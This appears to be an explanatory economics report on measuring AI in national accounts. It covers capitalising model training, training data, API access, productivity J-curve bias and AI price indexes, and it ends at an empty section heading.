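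The effect on GDP also depends on who buys the services. Suppose the cloud company's $70 million of sales is all value added. If households buy the lab's services, GDP is −10 + 70 = $60 million with training expensed, and 55 + 70 = $125 million with training capitalised. If businesses buy them, the $60 million is intermediate consumption, so GDP is zero with training expensed and $65 million with training capitalised, apart from anything extra the businesses produce. For a lab that sells mainly to businesses, the model may therefore be the only direct addition to GDP.

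GDP counts the servers when the cloud company buys them, and then counts the model, whose cost includes rent on the same servers. Counting both is correct because GDP is a gross measure, which means it does not deduct depreciation. A steel mill and the machines made from its steel both appear in GDP for the same reason. Net domestic product does deduct depreciation, including the value the servers lost while the lab was training the model.

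A more serious drawback of valuing a model at cost is that one that cost $65 million and attracts no customers counts as the same amount of investment as one that cost the same and earns $1 billion. National accountants also accept this for in-house software, but there are so few AI labs that the successes and failures may not average out.

Many model versions might also fail to qualify as fixed assets under a strict reading of the SNA, which requires that producers use an asset for more than a year. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models well short of that age. The United Nations faced the same problem with data, which often goes out of date within a year. Its draft lets statisticians who cannot separate the costs of short-lived and long-lived data capitalise both and assume a short average life, although this overstates value added. The same compromise would suit AI models, because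 some of what a lab pays for in training one version is still useful in the next.

### Losses in company accounts

Company accounts look much more like the expensed column. US accounting rules (GAAP) generally require companies to expense research and development spending as they incur it. Companies can capitalise some spending on software for their own use, but an amendment that the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued in 2025 lets them start only once they will probably complete the project. Novel or unproven functions make that condition harder to meet. Training a frontier model would often not meet it, because developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it.

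The lab in the example would report revenue of $60 million, costs of $90 million and a loss of $30 million. In national accounts with training capitalised, the same lab has an operating surplus of $35 million, because the $65 million model is counted as part of its output.

Anthropic's accounts follow the company rule at least for training, which is included in its compute and infrastructure expense. Rijo reported that the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. If 60 percent of that quarter's computing expense went into creating models, as in Epoch AI's figures for 2025, capitalising that share alone would turn the loss into a surplus of more than $5 billion, before any depreciation of the models. A developer can therefore report a loss while adding a good deal to GDP.

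A company deducts the cost of training a model at once, while national accountants deduct it gradually as the model depreciates. Both methods give the same total profit over the model's life. But if a lab spends more on training every year, its own accounts will continue to show less profit than the national accounts do.

### AI and training data in the 2025 rules

The 2008 SNA did not mention AI. A task team working on the new edition concluded that AI was already covered as software, and recommended naming it in a new class, "computer software, including artificial intelligence systems" (guidance note DZ.7, the final version of which is the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*). Within that class, AI has an "of which" line, which shows how much of the total is AI. For example, a country might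 report software investment of $500 billion, of which AI is $50 billion.

The new line does not change the total. Germany's statisticians said in the consultation on the note that the proposals would affect GDP only through the recording of training data. Several countries also doubted that they could produce figures for the line. According to the Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the National Accounts* (2022), 38 of 48 respondents supported the new class, but six of the ten from the European Union opposed it, mostly for practical reasons. The draft chapter encourages reporting AI separately but does not require it.

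National accounts class a machine with built-in AI as machinery, not software. When a farmer buys a self-driving tractor, the purchase counts as a tractor, and the AI is one of its qualities. The weather and positioning data that the tractor needs every day is intermediate consumption.

Training data was harder to classify than the model itself. The first version of the Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts' note, *Recording Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* (2021), included the cost of training data in the value of an AI system made in-house. The task team reasoned that a developer assembles the data for that system and, if selling it, would set a price high enough to recover the cost. By the 2022 consultation, the team had reversed its position, and the endorsed version still requires developers to leave the cost of training data out of the AI system's value and count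 it as a separate data asset.

The change was meant to prevent double counting, because another guidance note, DZ.6, had recommended treating data as a separate asset. Suppose the lab in the example also pays people $10 million to write and grade answers for training. Under the 2021 version, the lab has an AI asset of $75 million, while under the endorsed version it has an AI asset of $65 million and a data asset of $10 million. If statisticians applied the 2021 rule and also capitalised the data separately, they would record $85 million of investment from $75 million of spending.

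Ten of the 48 respondents disagreed with the new treatment, largely because they expected difficulty separating data from software. The treatment also creates an inconsistency, which the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts acknowledged. If the lab sold its model outright, the price would probably cover the $10 million of data, so the buyer's AI asset would include a cost that the lab's own AI asset leaves out.

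The later drafts still differ on whether the cost of an AI system can include data. The United Nations draft chapter lets statisticians include data that a developer assembled solely to make that system and cannot use again. A United Nations note for the handbook on measuring data excludes the value of capitalised data from the cost of other products, however much they depend on it. The choice does not affect GDP if statisticians count the cost exactly once, but it does affect the reported size of the AI and data stocks. Comparisons between countries could therefore be misleading if only some of them use the exception.

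Because statisticians value data at cost, a lab that collects text from the public web records only what it spent on collecting and storing it, however useful the text turns out to be. If the lab instead pays a newspaper for limited, non-exclusive access to its archive, statisticians generally treat the payment as buying a service. They would treat general rights to use the archive for more than a year as an asset. Even when the fee is for a service, it can still be counted in investment as part of the cost of producing the model.

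### How far the United States has got

American GDP still follows the 2008 SNA. According to the OECD's *Investment*, too few countries are likely to have data under the 2025 SNA for international comparison before about 2030. Investment in AI also has no standard definition yet.

Training still counts towards American GDP, because BEA already capitalises R&D and software. Highfill and colleagues show how these categories capture AI, which they do not regard as a type of asset in itself. In one of their examples, a telephone company's own staff develop an AI system for customer service, doing $50 worth of research to create the AI and $50 worth of programming to build the application. BEA would record $50 of investment in R&D and $50 in software, and GDP would rise by $100.

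The published figures do not show AI separately. BEA's detailed tables have no product category for AI alone, although they have separate entries for three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking. A survey for 2019 found 2,590 American companies with spending on AI-related R&D, but the government has not asked the question consistently since. Highfill and colleagues suggest a satellite account, a set of supplementary statistics on one part of the economy, like those BEA produces for tourism and the digital economy. Such accounts often take years to develop.

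BEA has gone further in measuring data. In a BEA working paper, Santiago Calderón (2026) published experimental estimates of what American organisations invest in data and databases for their own use. The calculation starts by multiplying each occupation's wages by the share of working time spent creating lasting data. Santiago Calderón estimated these shares largely from the skills listed in job advertisements. The shares are 90 percent for data entry keyers, 60 percent for database administrators, 40 percent for data scientists and 10 percent for software developers.

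The next step removes time that BEA already counts elsewhere. If people in an occupation spend 40 percent of their time on data and 20 percent of them work mainly in R&D, the share falls to 40 × (1 − 0.2) = 32 percent. Finally, the method scales up the labour cost to allow for computers, electricity and other inputs, using the ratio of output to labour costs in two computing industries.

The result was $875 billion of investment in 2024, up from $205 billion in 1997. That is about 3 percent of American GDP, although the estimated effect on GDP growth is below a tenth of a percentage point a year. Much of the $875 billion comes from the work of accountants, clerks and other office staff, and the estimate deliberately excludes data created for R&D, so it does not measure spending on AI training data. If an AI lab's staff prepare training data as part of a research project, BEA's method leaves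 the cost in R&D, while the endorsed version of DZ.7 would put it under data.

Scaling up from wages could also badly underestimate investment in AI models. BEA uses the same general approach, based on the cost of production, for in-house software. If it applied a scaling factor of 2 to the lab in the worked example, the $15 million of development wages would become $30 million of investment, less than half of the $65 million the lab actually spent. The estimate would fall short because computing costs are much higher relative to wages at AI labs than at most software companies. BEA bases its R&D estimates mainly on surveys of spending, which would capture the full amount if the lab reported its computing bill as R&D. Classifying training as software rather than R&D could therefore change measured GDP substantially, even though in principle it should have no effect.

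### API access and the cost of reorganising

Users of AI models mostly pay as they go. Under the SNA's rules for software, a licence is an asset of the user if it lasts more than a year and the user takes on the risks and rewards of ownership. Regular payments without a long-term contract are purchases of a service, so a business's per-token payments count as intermediate consumption. The draft said little about this case. The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* notes that the editors proposed mentioning AI services in the passage on cloud computing after a respondent complained that the chapter did not explain them.

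Whether spending on a model counts as investment depends more on the contract than on what the customer does with the model. A company that buys a two-year licence to run a model has probably made an investment, but using the same model through an API for two years does not count as one. For practical reasons, the United Nations draft also treats automatically renewing one-year software licences as assets.

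API spending can still be counted as part of investment if the customer uses the API to make an asset. Highfill and colleagues give the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and then sells a custom program for $100. The $25 is intermediate consumption, but the program is an investment by its buyer, so GDP rises by $100. The AI provider's value added is $25 and the software company's is $75. They warn against treating the $25 as the value of AI's contribution, since any gain in productivity would appear in the software company's surplus, where statisticians cannot separate it from the rest.

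This is harder to record correctly when a company writes software for itself. If the company replaces half of its programmers with AI tools and produces the same software, an estimate based on programmers' wages will fall by half. BEA could correct for this with a higher scaling factor. In the data estimates, however, the factor is a ten-year average, so it would respond slowly to a sudden change in how people write software.

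Free chatbots raise a different problem, because statisticians value what a business produces by what it charges, so a free answer has a value of zero. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, an earlier draft of the chapter, gives the usual defence that the price of a paid version covers the cost of the free one, so total output includes the free version indirectly. But this assumes that the company's revenue covers its operating costs. OpenAI's costs were far higher than its revenue in 2025, and although some of those costs were for training, investors may well have paid for part of the free service. In that case, the cost of providing it reduces OpenAI's value added, with no sales revenue to offset it.

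Spending on reorganisation is the least visible kind. Suppose an insurer redesigns its underwriting around an AI model, creating a process that may last for years. If it hires consultants to do this, statisticians usually record the fee as intermediate consumption. If its own managers spend six months on the redesign instead, their salaries appear as wages, but the accounts don't record the redesign as output.

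In the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue that this spending meets the ordinary test for investment because its benefits last. They draw on work by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who showed that a factory with flexible new machinery must also change its jobs, supplier relationships, flows of information and incentives, and that these changes are worthwhile only when made together. Organisational capital is the value of having worked out such a combination. AI may blur the category further, because a company can now buy software that monitors its supply chain and flags problems, which used to be part of a manager's job. It is unclear whether the company is then investing in its organisation or buying a service.

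### Capital that users rent through the cloud

Treating API access as intermediate consumption also affects which industries appear to use capital. A bakery that buys an AI system to plan its production owns an asset, and part of its profit is the return on that asset. If the bakery instead uses the same system through an API, its accounts show only a purchased service, even though the payments are in substance largely rent on the capital behind that service. Bontadini and colleagues call this "shadow capital".

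Suppose each bakery has sales of $1,000, spends $500 on ingredients and pays $400 in wages. The system is worth $60 a year to its user:

| | Bakery that owns the system | Bakery that pays for access |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ingredients | $500 | $500 |
| Payments for AI access | $0 | $60 |
| Value added | $500 | $440 |
| Wages | $400 | $400 |
| Capital income | $100 | $40 |
| Capital's share of value added | 20% | 9% |

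The missing $60 appears in the AI supplier's accounts. If the supplier is in the same country, GDP and total capital income are the same in both cases. But for anyone who wants to know where the capital is used, capital income looks too low in baking and too high in the software industry.

This matters to Bontadini and colleagues because they want to use income shares to find out how far AI has spread. In their simplest model, an industry produces with AI capital and labour, and

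ln(sAI / sL) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(w / r)

Here sAI and sL are the shares of income that go to AI capital and to labour, w is the wage and r is the rental price of AI capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms switch between labour and AI capital, as the percentage by which AI capital per worker rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the rental price. Cheaper AI raises the share of income that goes to AI capital if σ is above 1 and lowers it if σ is below 1.

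If σ = 1.5 and the rental price of AI halves while wages stay the same, the ratio of AI income to wages rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41. For the bakery that owns its system, AI income rises from $60 to about $85. The other bakery's accounts show a larger bill for services, but no AI capital before or after the price change. An economist who looked only at capital income in baking would miss the second bakery's use of AI.

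Bontadini and colleagues propose counting part of the payments as capital income of the industries that use AI. Only part should count because the price of an API call also covers electricity and the supplier's staff, and users cannot see the split. The same problem arises with rented physical capital. When a builder rents a crane, the return on the crane goes to the rental company, and economists have long accepted this. The United Nations draft acknowledges that computing capital's contribution to growth is harder to measure when firms buy cloud services instead of owning computers. It recommends publishing more detail on who buys these services, but does not reclassify them.

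If the supplier is abroad, the error no longer cancels out within one country. A German bakery's payments to an American AI company are German imports and American exports, so the return on the capital appears in American GDP. This assumes that statisticians know where the service came from. The payments are fairly easy to trace, but the location of the servers that did the work may not be, because cloud companies can move work between data centres in different countries.

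## How does unrecorded investment distort measured productivity?

A company that reorganises itself around a new technology pays for the work at once and benefits from it later. If statisticians do not count the work as investment, measured productivity is at first too low and later too high. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models this pattern for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which firms in almost every industry can use. The J is the shape of the gap between measured and true TFP growth, which dips below zero and then climbs above it.

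### An apparent loss, then an apparent gain

Suppose a chain of bakeries has 100 employees and value added of $10 million a year. It starts using an AI model to plan production, and ten employees stop baking for a year to redesign the work around it. Leaving aside the price of the AI, value added falls to $9 million with the same staff and ovens, so measured TFP falls by 10 percent. But the chain now has a better way of working. If statisticians valued the redesign at the $1 million of baking that the chain gave up, output would still be $10 million and TFP would be unchanged.

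The next year, all 100 employees are baking again, and the new system raises value added to $10.3 million. Measured TFP jumps by 14 percent. But suppose the user cost of the redesign is 30 percent a year, made up of a 5 percent return and 25 percent depreciation. The extra $0.3 million is then exactly what a $1 million asset should earn, so growth accounting should credit it to capital, and true TFP did not change in either year.

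Statisticians miss some output in the year a firm makes an unrecorded investment, and they miss an input the next year, when the firm uses the resulting capital. An economy contains firms at both stages, so both errors occur at once and partly cancel out.

### Deriving the bias

Measured TFP growth is gY − gX, where gY is the growth of measured output and gX is the growth of measured inputs (labour and recorded capital, weighted by their income shares). Full output also includes hidden investment, which makes up a share sI of full output and grows at the rate gI. Full output therefore grows at

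(1 − sI) × gY + sI × gI

Hidden capital is the stock that this investment builds up. If it earns a share sK of all income and grows at the rate gK, then all inputs together grow at

(1 − sK) × gX + sK × gK

True TFP growth is the first expression minus the second. Subtracting it from gY − gX gives the bias:

measured − true TFP growth = sK × (gK − gX) − sI × (gI − gY)

The first term is the effect of leaving hidden capital out of inputs, which makes measured TFP growth too high when that capital grows faster than other inputs. The second is the effect of leaving hidden investment out of output, which makes measured TFP growth too low when that investment grows faster than measured output. The second term is usually larger early on, because investment can multiply within a few years while the capital stock is still small.

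The table applies the formula at two dates, with the same growth of measured output and inputs at both:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of measured output (gY) | 3% | 3% |
| Growth of measured inputs (gX) | 2% | 2% |
| Hidden investment's share of full output (sI) | 4% | 5% |
| Growth of hidden investment (gI) | 50% | 3% |
| Hidden capital's share of income (sK) | 2% | 6% |
| Growth of hidden capital (gK) | 30% | 12% |
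| Effect of the missing input | +0.56 points | +0.60 points |
| Effect of the missing output | −1.88 points | 0 |
| **Bias** | **−1.3 points** | **+0.6 points** |
| Measured TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| True TFP growth | 2.3% | 0.4% |

Measured TFP growth stays at 1 percent while true growth falls from 2.3 percent to 0.4 percent. Unrecorded investment is a larger share of output at the later date, but it no longer holds down measured growth because it is growing at the same rate as measured output. A large amount of unrecorded investment therefore does not by itself mean that measured productivity growth is too low.

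For simplicity, the formula assumes that labour and recorded capital keep the same relative weights. In practice, growth accountants credit all measured capital income to recorded capital. In the early case, firms deduct hidden investment worth 4 percent of full output as a cost, while hidden capital earns only 2 percent. Recorded capital therefore appears to earn 2 percent of full output less than it does, so its weight is too low. In the late case, it appears to earn 1 percent of full output more than it does.

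The US figures from Corrado, Hulten and Sichel for 1995–2003 resemble the late case. Counting intangibles added more to the contribution of capital than to output growth, so leaving them out had made TFP growth look too high, even during a computer boom. The direction of the bias depends on which assets are missing and how quickly firms are building them, so economists have to estimate it.

### Inferring hidden investment from share prices

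Brynjolfsson and his co-authors inferred unrecorded investment from the stock market. They started from the theory of adjustment costs, the spending beyond the purchase price that a firm needs to put new capital to work. When a firm installs software, for example, it may also have to train staff and redesign jobs. Investors who understand this will value the firm for both the software and the unrecorded assets that came with it.

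Suppose a company owns $100 million of buildings and machines and $20 million of software, and its shares and debt are worth $160 million. If the buildings and machines are worth what they cost, the remaining $60 million is attributed to the software, or $3 for every dollar spent on it. The company would normally keep buying software until another dollar of it added only a dollar to the company's value. The theory supposes that it stops sooner because each dollar of software requires another $2 of unrecorded spending. If the company then buys $5 million of software, economists add $10 million of unrecorded investment to its output.

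Economists estimate these values by regression across many firms. The regression shows how much unrecorded investment accompanies each dollar of recorded investment, while the growth of recorded investment determines the timing of the J-curve.

With this method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in official measures, once they adjusted for intangibles related to computer hardware and software. This gap in the level of TFP built up over many years, since an average error of half a percentage point in annual growth would take about thirty years to produce it. Software accounted for more of the effect than hardware, and they judged the distortion from R&D to be minimal. They argued that investment in AI could hold down measured productivity in the same way, but their estimates stop five years before the release of ChatGPT.

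The inference depends on the assumption that the gap between a company's value and its recorded assets consists of other assets. A monopoly also has a market value above the cost of its capital, and it stops investing early because selling more would force it to cut its prices. If $20 million of the example company's value comes from monopoly profits, only $40 million comes from the software and its hidden complements. Hidden investment is then $1 per dollar of software instead of $2, and the estimated bias in productivity is about half as large.

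Changes in expectations also distort the estimate. If investors become more optimistic and the company's value rises by a quarter, to $200 million, the same calculation gives $4 of hidden investment per dollar of software, although the company has built nothing new. Bontadini and colleagues point out that valuations now reflect beliefs about how fast AI will become cheaper and how much output it will add. Estimates based on share prices during an AI boom could therefore greatly exaggerate hidden investment.

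There is some evidence that hidden assets explain part of the gap. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, cite earlier work by Miyagawa, Takizawa and Edamura on Japanese information technology companies. These companies' market value was higher than the cost of their tangible capital, but the ratio of market value to capital came closer to one when the researchers added estimates of unrecorded intangibles to the capital. That supports the general approach, but it does not show how much of any particular company's excess value comes from intangibles and how much from monopoly profits.

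### Tests in five countries

In the Spring 2026 issue of the *International Productivity Monitor*, Bounfour and colleagues applied the share price method to listed firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Japan from 2006 to 2020. They regressed each firm's market value on its buildings, machinery, R&D and software, and added organisational capital in a second version. They built organisational capital from 27 percent of firms' selling, general and administrative costs, depreciated at 40 percent a year.

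Official TFP growth turned out to be much too low only in the United States. Adjusting for the hidden costs of software produced a gap between official and adjusted growth that reached 1.4 percentage points a year. Including R&D and organisational capital as well raised the peak to 1.6 points, in 2019. Adjusting for R&D alone produced a gap of at most 0.4 points. In Germany and the United Kingdom, the software gap stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period, and in France and Japan it was nearly flat.

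Bounfour and colleagues suggest that American firms bear the cost of developing new software, while European and Japanese firms use the results and have been reluctant to reorganise. By the official data they cite, France invested 16 percent of value added in intangibles, almost the same as the 16.3 percent in the United States. They conclude that investors see a difference that the national accounts miss. But the contrast could also come from share prices, since investors may have valued American firms more highly for other reasons, such as the profits of dominant platforms. The regression allows for movements that affect all firms in a given year, but this would not remove a premium on firms that own a lot of software.

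The software data are also weak. Firms do not report their software stocks consistently, so Bounfour and colleagues estimated each firm's stock by multiplying its total assets by the average share of software in its industry. Two firms of equal size in the same industry therefore get almost the same figure, even if only one has rebuilt its business around software. To account for subscriptions, they assumed that these made up 3 percent of administrative and selling costs in all five countries, a figure taken from a Japanese survey.

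Some results also contradicted the theory because investors appeared to value a dollar of software or R&D at less than a dollar, which would imply negative hidden investment. Bounfour and colleagues treated these results as anomalies and replaced them with the average for all five countries. They report that setting hidden investment to zero instead leads to the same conclusions. Their peak estimate for American software is twice the 0.7 points that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found for the years after 2006. The two teams agree that the bias exists, but its size depends heavily on the method.

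The later part of the J-curve, in which measured TFP growth is too high, is harder to find. In the American data, the gap was still widening near the end of the period. In the United Kingdom, measured growth was too low by up to 0.8 points, but the effect of organisational capital changed sign after 2018. Earlier work by Miyagawa, Tonogi and Ishikawa found at least two complete J-curves in Japan's technology-intensive industries between the late 1990s and the 2010s.

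### A test without share prices

*Unveiling the J-curve* (Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, 2025) used records of transactions between Belgian businesses, rather than stock market data, to measure how much each firm spent on software, R&D, design, training and organisation. Firms tend to spend on intangibles in bursts, so the study could compare how measured productivity changed after a burst with how it changed at firms that had not had one.

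They found that leaving out this investment made measured TFP about 3 percent too low over seven years, or roughly 0.4 points a year. That error is large relative to measured TFP growth, which averaged only about 1 percent a year. It is well below the American peak of 1.6 points, but the two figures are not directly comparable because one is an average over seven years and the other is for a single year.

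Transactions between firms are stronger evidence than share prices that the problem is real, because monopoly profits and investors' moods do not appear in a firm's purchases. But they omit what a firm's own managers spend on a redesign. Bijnens and colleagues found the largest errors at small, young firms with little physical capital. Few such firms have listed shares, so the share price method may miss the firms with the largest errors.

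### AI in American factories

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey factories about their use of AI in 2021. The survey covered technologies such as machine vision and tasks such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. It predates ChatGPT, so the AI it recorded was mostly systems that make predictions from factory data. Only 22.8 percent of plants used any AI.

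The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use and estimated its effect in three ways. Each figure below is for an increase of one standard deviation in the index:

| Comparison | Sample | Estimated effect on TFP |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that are similar in other respects | About 28,500 plants, 2021 | −1.3% |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having AI expertise | The same plants, but informative about roughly 3% of them | −44% |
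| The same firms before and after adoption | About 55,000 firms, 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |

All three estimates are negative, but the second is more than twenty times as large as the others. It relies on a question about what had prevented or delayed the use of AI. Plants that did not name a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle used 0.083 standard deviations more AI and had about 6 percent lower labour productivity. If AI is the only reason for the productivity difference, a full standard deviation increase in AI use would have about twelve times the effect. Labour productivity would fall by more than half, or TFP by 44 percent after an adjustment for capital.

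Multiplying by twelve also multiplies any other difference between the two groups. For example, managers who name expertise as a barrier may have looked into AI seriously, and such managers may run better plants. The researchers checked for this among small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where expertise did not predict AI use. Productivity was about the same whether or not managers there named the barrier, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out. Even if the 44 percent estimate is right, it applies to marginal adopters, which tended to have less digital data than the average plant. The estimates of 1 to 2 percent are a better guide to typical early users.

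*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plant's earlier productivity does not predict whether it uses AI. This is evidence against the explanation that weak plants turn to AI as a remedy, which could also produce a negative correlation between AI use and productivity.

Firms that used AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 0.8 percent more growth in employment, 0.5 percent more in revenue and 0.3 percent more in labour productivity. For the average firm, this later gain in labour productivity was much smaller than the earlier loss of about 2 percent. McElheran and colleagues warn that the later figures are probably too favourable, because they cover only firms that survived and may partly reflect which firms chose AI. Their data do not show whether or when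 the typical adopter recovered its losses.

The estimates imply that between 2012 and 2017, AI use raised productivity at firms younger than about 13 years and lowered it at older ones. At older plants, AI use also led managers to abandon established practices, such as reviewing performance figures with frontline workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. By one calculation, the loss of these practices explains about half of the productivity loss at those plants.

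### Real losses and hidden investment

McElheran and colleagues conclude that the early losses are real disruption and not just a measurement error. The bakery's lost bread was also a real loss, and it counted as investment only because the chain got a lasting improvement in return. Growth accountants therefore need to know how much of the disruption in these factories produced lasting improvements.

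National accountants already record some of the adjustment as investment, including the additional industrial robots and half-finished goods at plants that used more AI. Other changes reduced capital, as when a plant stopped sharing performance figures with its workers and so lost part of its organisational capital. If statisticians treated the whole cost of adopting AI as investment, they would count some of this loss as a new asset.

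Plant-level figures can also miss gains elsewhere in the same firm. McElheran and colleagues estimate that AI use at a firm's other plants raised labour productivity by about 40 percent at plants that did not use it. That estimate relies on a similar question about expertise and is probably no more precise than the 44 percent loss. But if even a small part of the gain is real, losses at individual plants overstate the loss to the firm.

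### Why capitalising training removes only part of the bias

Capitalising the training of AI models corrects the measured output of AI developers, but it doesn't count the bakery's redesign as investment, because the bakery is a customer. Bontadini and colleagues distinguish the AI capital that developers produce from the organisational capital that firms using AI must also build before they get the full benefit. National accounts mostly leave out organisational capital.

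Suppose that a quarter of the hidden investment in the early case is model training and the rest is reorganisation by customers. Training is then 1 percent of full output and reorganisation 3 percent, and the income from hidden capital divides in the same proportions. Once statisticians capitalise the training, measured TFP growth rises from 1.0 to 1.3 percent. True growth is still 2.3 percent, so the bias shrinks only from −1.3 to −1.0 percentage points. American accounts already include training in principle, so most of the investment they still miss would be customers' reorganisation.

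The share price method is poorly suited to finding this remainder. It attributes hidden spending to the software and other capital a firm records, but a firm that uses AI through an API may record no capital for it. An insurer could spend millions redesigning its underwriting around a rented model, and the method would either miss the spending or attribute it to the insurer's other assets.

Developers and customers may also invest at different times. In the model of Bontadini and colleagues, developers use AI to build better AI, which makes AI cheaper and speeds up their investment, while customers reorganise more slowly. Spending on training could therefore level off just as reorganisation begins to grow quickly. Accounts that capitalised only training would then include the slowdown in training but not the pickup in reorganisation, and measured TFP growth could become more misleading than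 before.

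## How should the price of AI be measured?

Even if statisticians recorded every dollar spent on AI, they would still need a deflator to work out how much AI the money bought. Suppose a developer's sales rise from $100 million to $200 million in a year. Its real output has doubled if prices have not changed, but quadrupled if the price of a given amount of AI has halved. The deflator affects measured real investment, and therefore the measured capital stock, just as much.

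When businesses buy the AI, the deflator mostly affects how measured productivity is divided among industries. Suppose bakeries bought the developer's services. If the deflator falls by half, the developer's real output doubles, but so does the amount of AI the bakeries used up, which statisticians subtract from the bakeries' output. Real GDP is the same, but measured productivity is higher at the developer and lower at the bakeries. The deflator changes real GDP directly only when households or foreigners buy the AI, or when it counts as investment.

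### What official software indexes miss

Official price indexes for software hardly fall. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, software was 2 percent cheaper in 2025 than in 2024. The price of software that firms write for themselves, which is closer to training a model in-house, fell by less than 1 percent in total between 2021 and 2023 in the bureau's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*.

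Bontadini and colleagues explain that the agency builds its software deflator from input costs and matched models. An input-cost index tracks software production costs such as programmers' pay. If a lab spends $65 million on a model this year and the same amount on a much better one next year, and wages and computing prices don't change, deflating the spending by this index shows no growth in real investment.

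A matched-model index follows the price of the same product from month to month. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) explains how such an index can capture quality improvements indirectly. When a better version comes out, competition should force sellers to discount the old one until buyers are indifferent between the two. The discount then equals the value of the improvement, so the index falls by the right amount.

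AI developers mostly don't discount their old models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly all major developers. List prices changed in only 3.5 percent of weekly observations. A matched-model index, which compares each model's price with its own earlier price, fell by 14 percent a year when every model counted equally. When Zhang and colleagues weighted models by use, the index rose by about 11 percent a year, because two popular models became more expensive after their launch promotions ended. Old models lose customers instead of becoming cheaper, so the index misses the improvement from newer models.

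Subscriptions make the price of AI harder to measure. The American consumer price index for software had fallen by about 5 percent a year for 25 years, but between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 73 percent. Some of the rise came from flash drives, which the index also covers and which had become about 70 percent more expensive. Barbarino and colleagues also point to companies that add AI to a fixed-price subscription and then raise the price to pay for the computing. Customers get more AI for their money, but the index doesn't explicitly adjust for software quality, so it records the higher price as inflation. In one of the researchers' scenarios, adjusting for AI quality and removing flash drives offset well over half of the rise.

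The price per token is not a good measure of the price of AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) leaves token prices out of its indicators because a better model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for the same task, and because large customers may pay less than the posted price.

### Three indexes of AI prices

Bontadini and colleagues measured the launch prices of frontier models, the most capable ones available, using 21 launches by five developers between March 2023 and March 2026. They averaged each model's prices for input and output tokens, then divided this average by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single number. Finally, they fitted a trend line.

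The trend line gives full weight to 13 launches and a quarter weight to six unusually expensive ones. It leaves out GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost $94.50 per million tokens, as a specialist product. It also leaves out R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that cost $1.37, because its price was considered a strategy for entering the market. The token price fell by 24.5 percent a year, and the price divided by capability fell by 38.5 percent. With only 19 launches, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure runs from a 14 percent fall to a 56 percent fall.

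Zhang and colleagues used a hedonic index, a method that statisticians also use for computers. It estimates how a product's price depends on its characteristics, then works out what a product with fixed characteristics would have cost at each date. In simplified form, the equation is:

ln(price) = week effect + b × ln(capability) + effects of other characteristics

The other characteristics are speed, how much text the model can handle at once, whether it reasons before answering and whether its weights are open. The week effect is the part of the log price that depends only on the date. If it falls by 1.24 over a year, the price at constant quality falls to e^−1.24 = 0.29 of its old level, a drop of 71 percent. That is the estimated annual rate between February 2024 and October 2026, with more weight given to models that customers used more.

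Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, also used OpenRouter prices, but looked for the cheapest way to buy a given level of performance. They sorted models into tiers by benchmark performance, found the lowest input price in each tier, and averaged the monthly changes in that price across tiers. A new top tier entered the average only in the month after it appeared, so its high launch price could not push the index up.

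The index fell by 97 percent a year, so each year a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens at the same level of performance. But models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so customers needed more tokens. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives about 16 times as much AI per dollar, or a price fall of 94 percent a year.

### Why the results differ

These methods can give different results for the same market. Suppose that only one model is on sale in the first year, with a capability score of 100 and a price of $10 per million tokens. A year later, that model still costs $10, a better model with a score of 125 also costs $10, and a new small model with a score of 100 costs $1. Customers use the old model and the small one equally.

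| Method | Price in first year | Price in second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched model | $10 for the old model | $10 for the old model | 0% |
| Frontier launch price divided by score | $10 ÷ 100 = $0.10 | $10 ÷ 125 = $0.08 | −20% |
| Hedonic, weighted by use | $10 for a score of 100 | $3.16 for a score of 100 (the geometric mean of $10 and $1) | −68% |
| Cheapest model in the tier | $10 for a score of 100 | $1 for a score of 100 | −90% |

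In the real data, much of the gap also comes from the treatment of cheap models. Bontadini and colleagues' index includes few of them and omits DeepSeek's R1. Korinek and McKelvey use only the cheapest model in each tier, which amounts to assuming that customers switch to a cheaper equivalent as soon as one appears. Zhang and colleagues include cheap models but also count the expensive ones that people keep using.

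The indexes also differ because only Korinek and McKelvey correct for longer answers. Applying their factor of 2.2 would shrink the hedonic index's yearly fall from 71 percent to about 36 percent and turn the 38.5 percent fall into a rise of about 35 percent. This correction is probably too large, because customers also pay for input tokens and the factor comes from benchmark questions rather than everyday use. But the direction of the smallest estimate still depends on whether price is measured per token or per answer.

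### What the choice does to real growth

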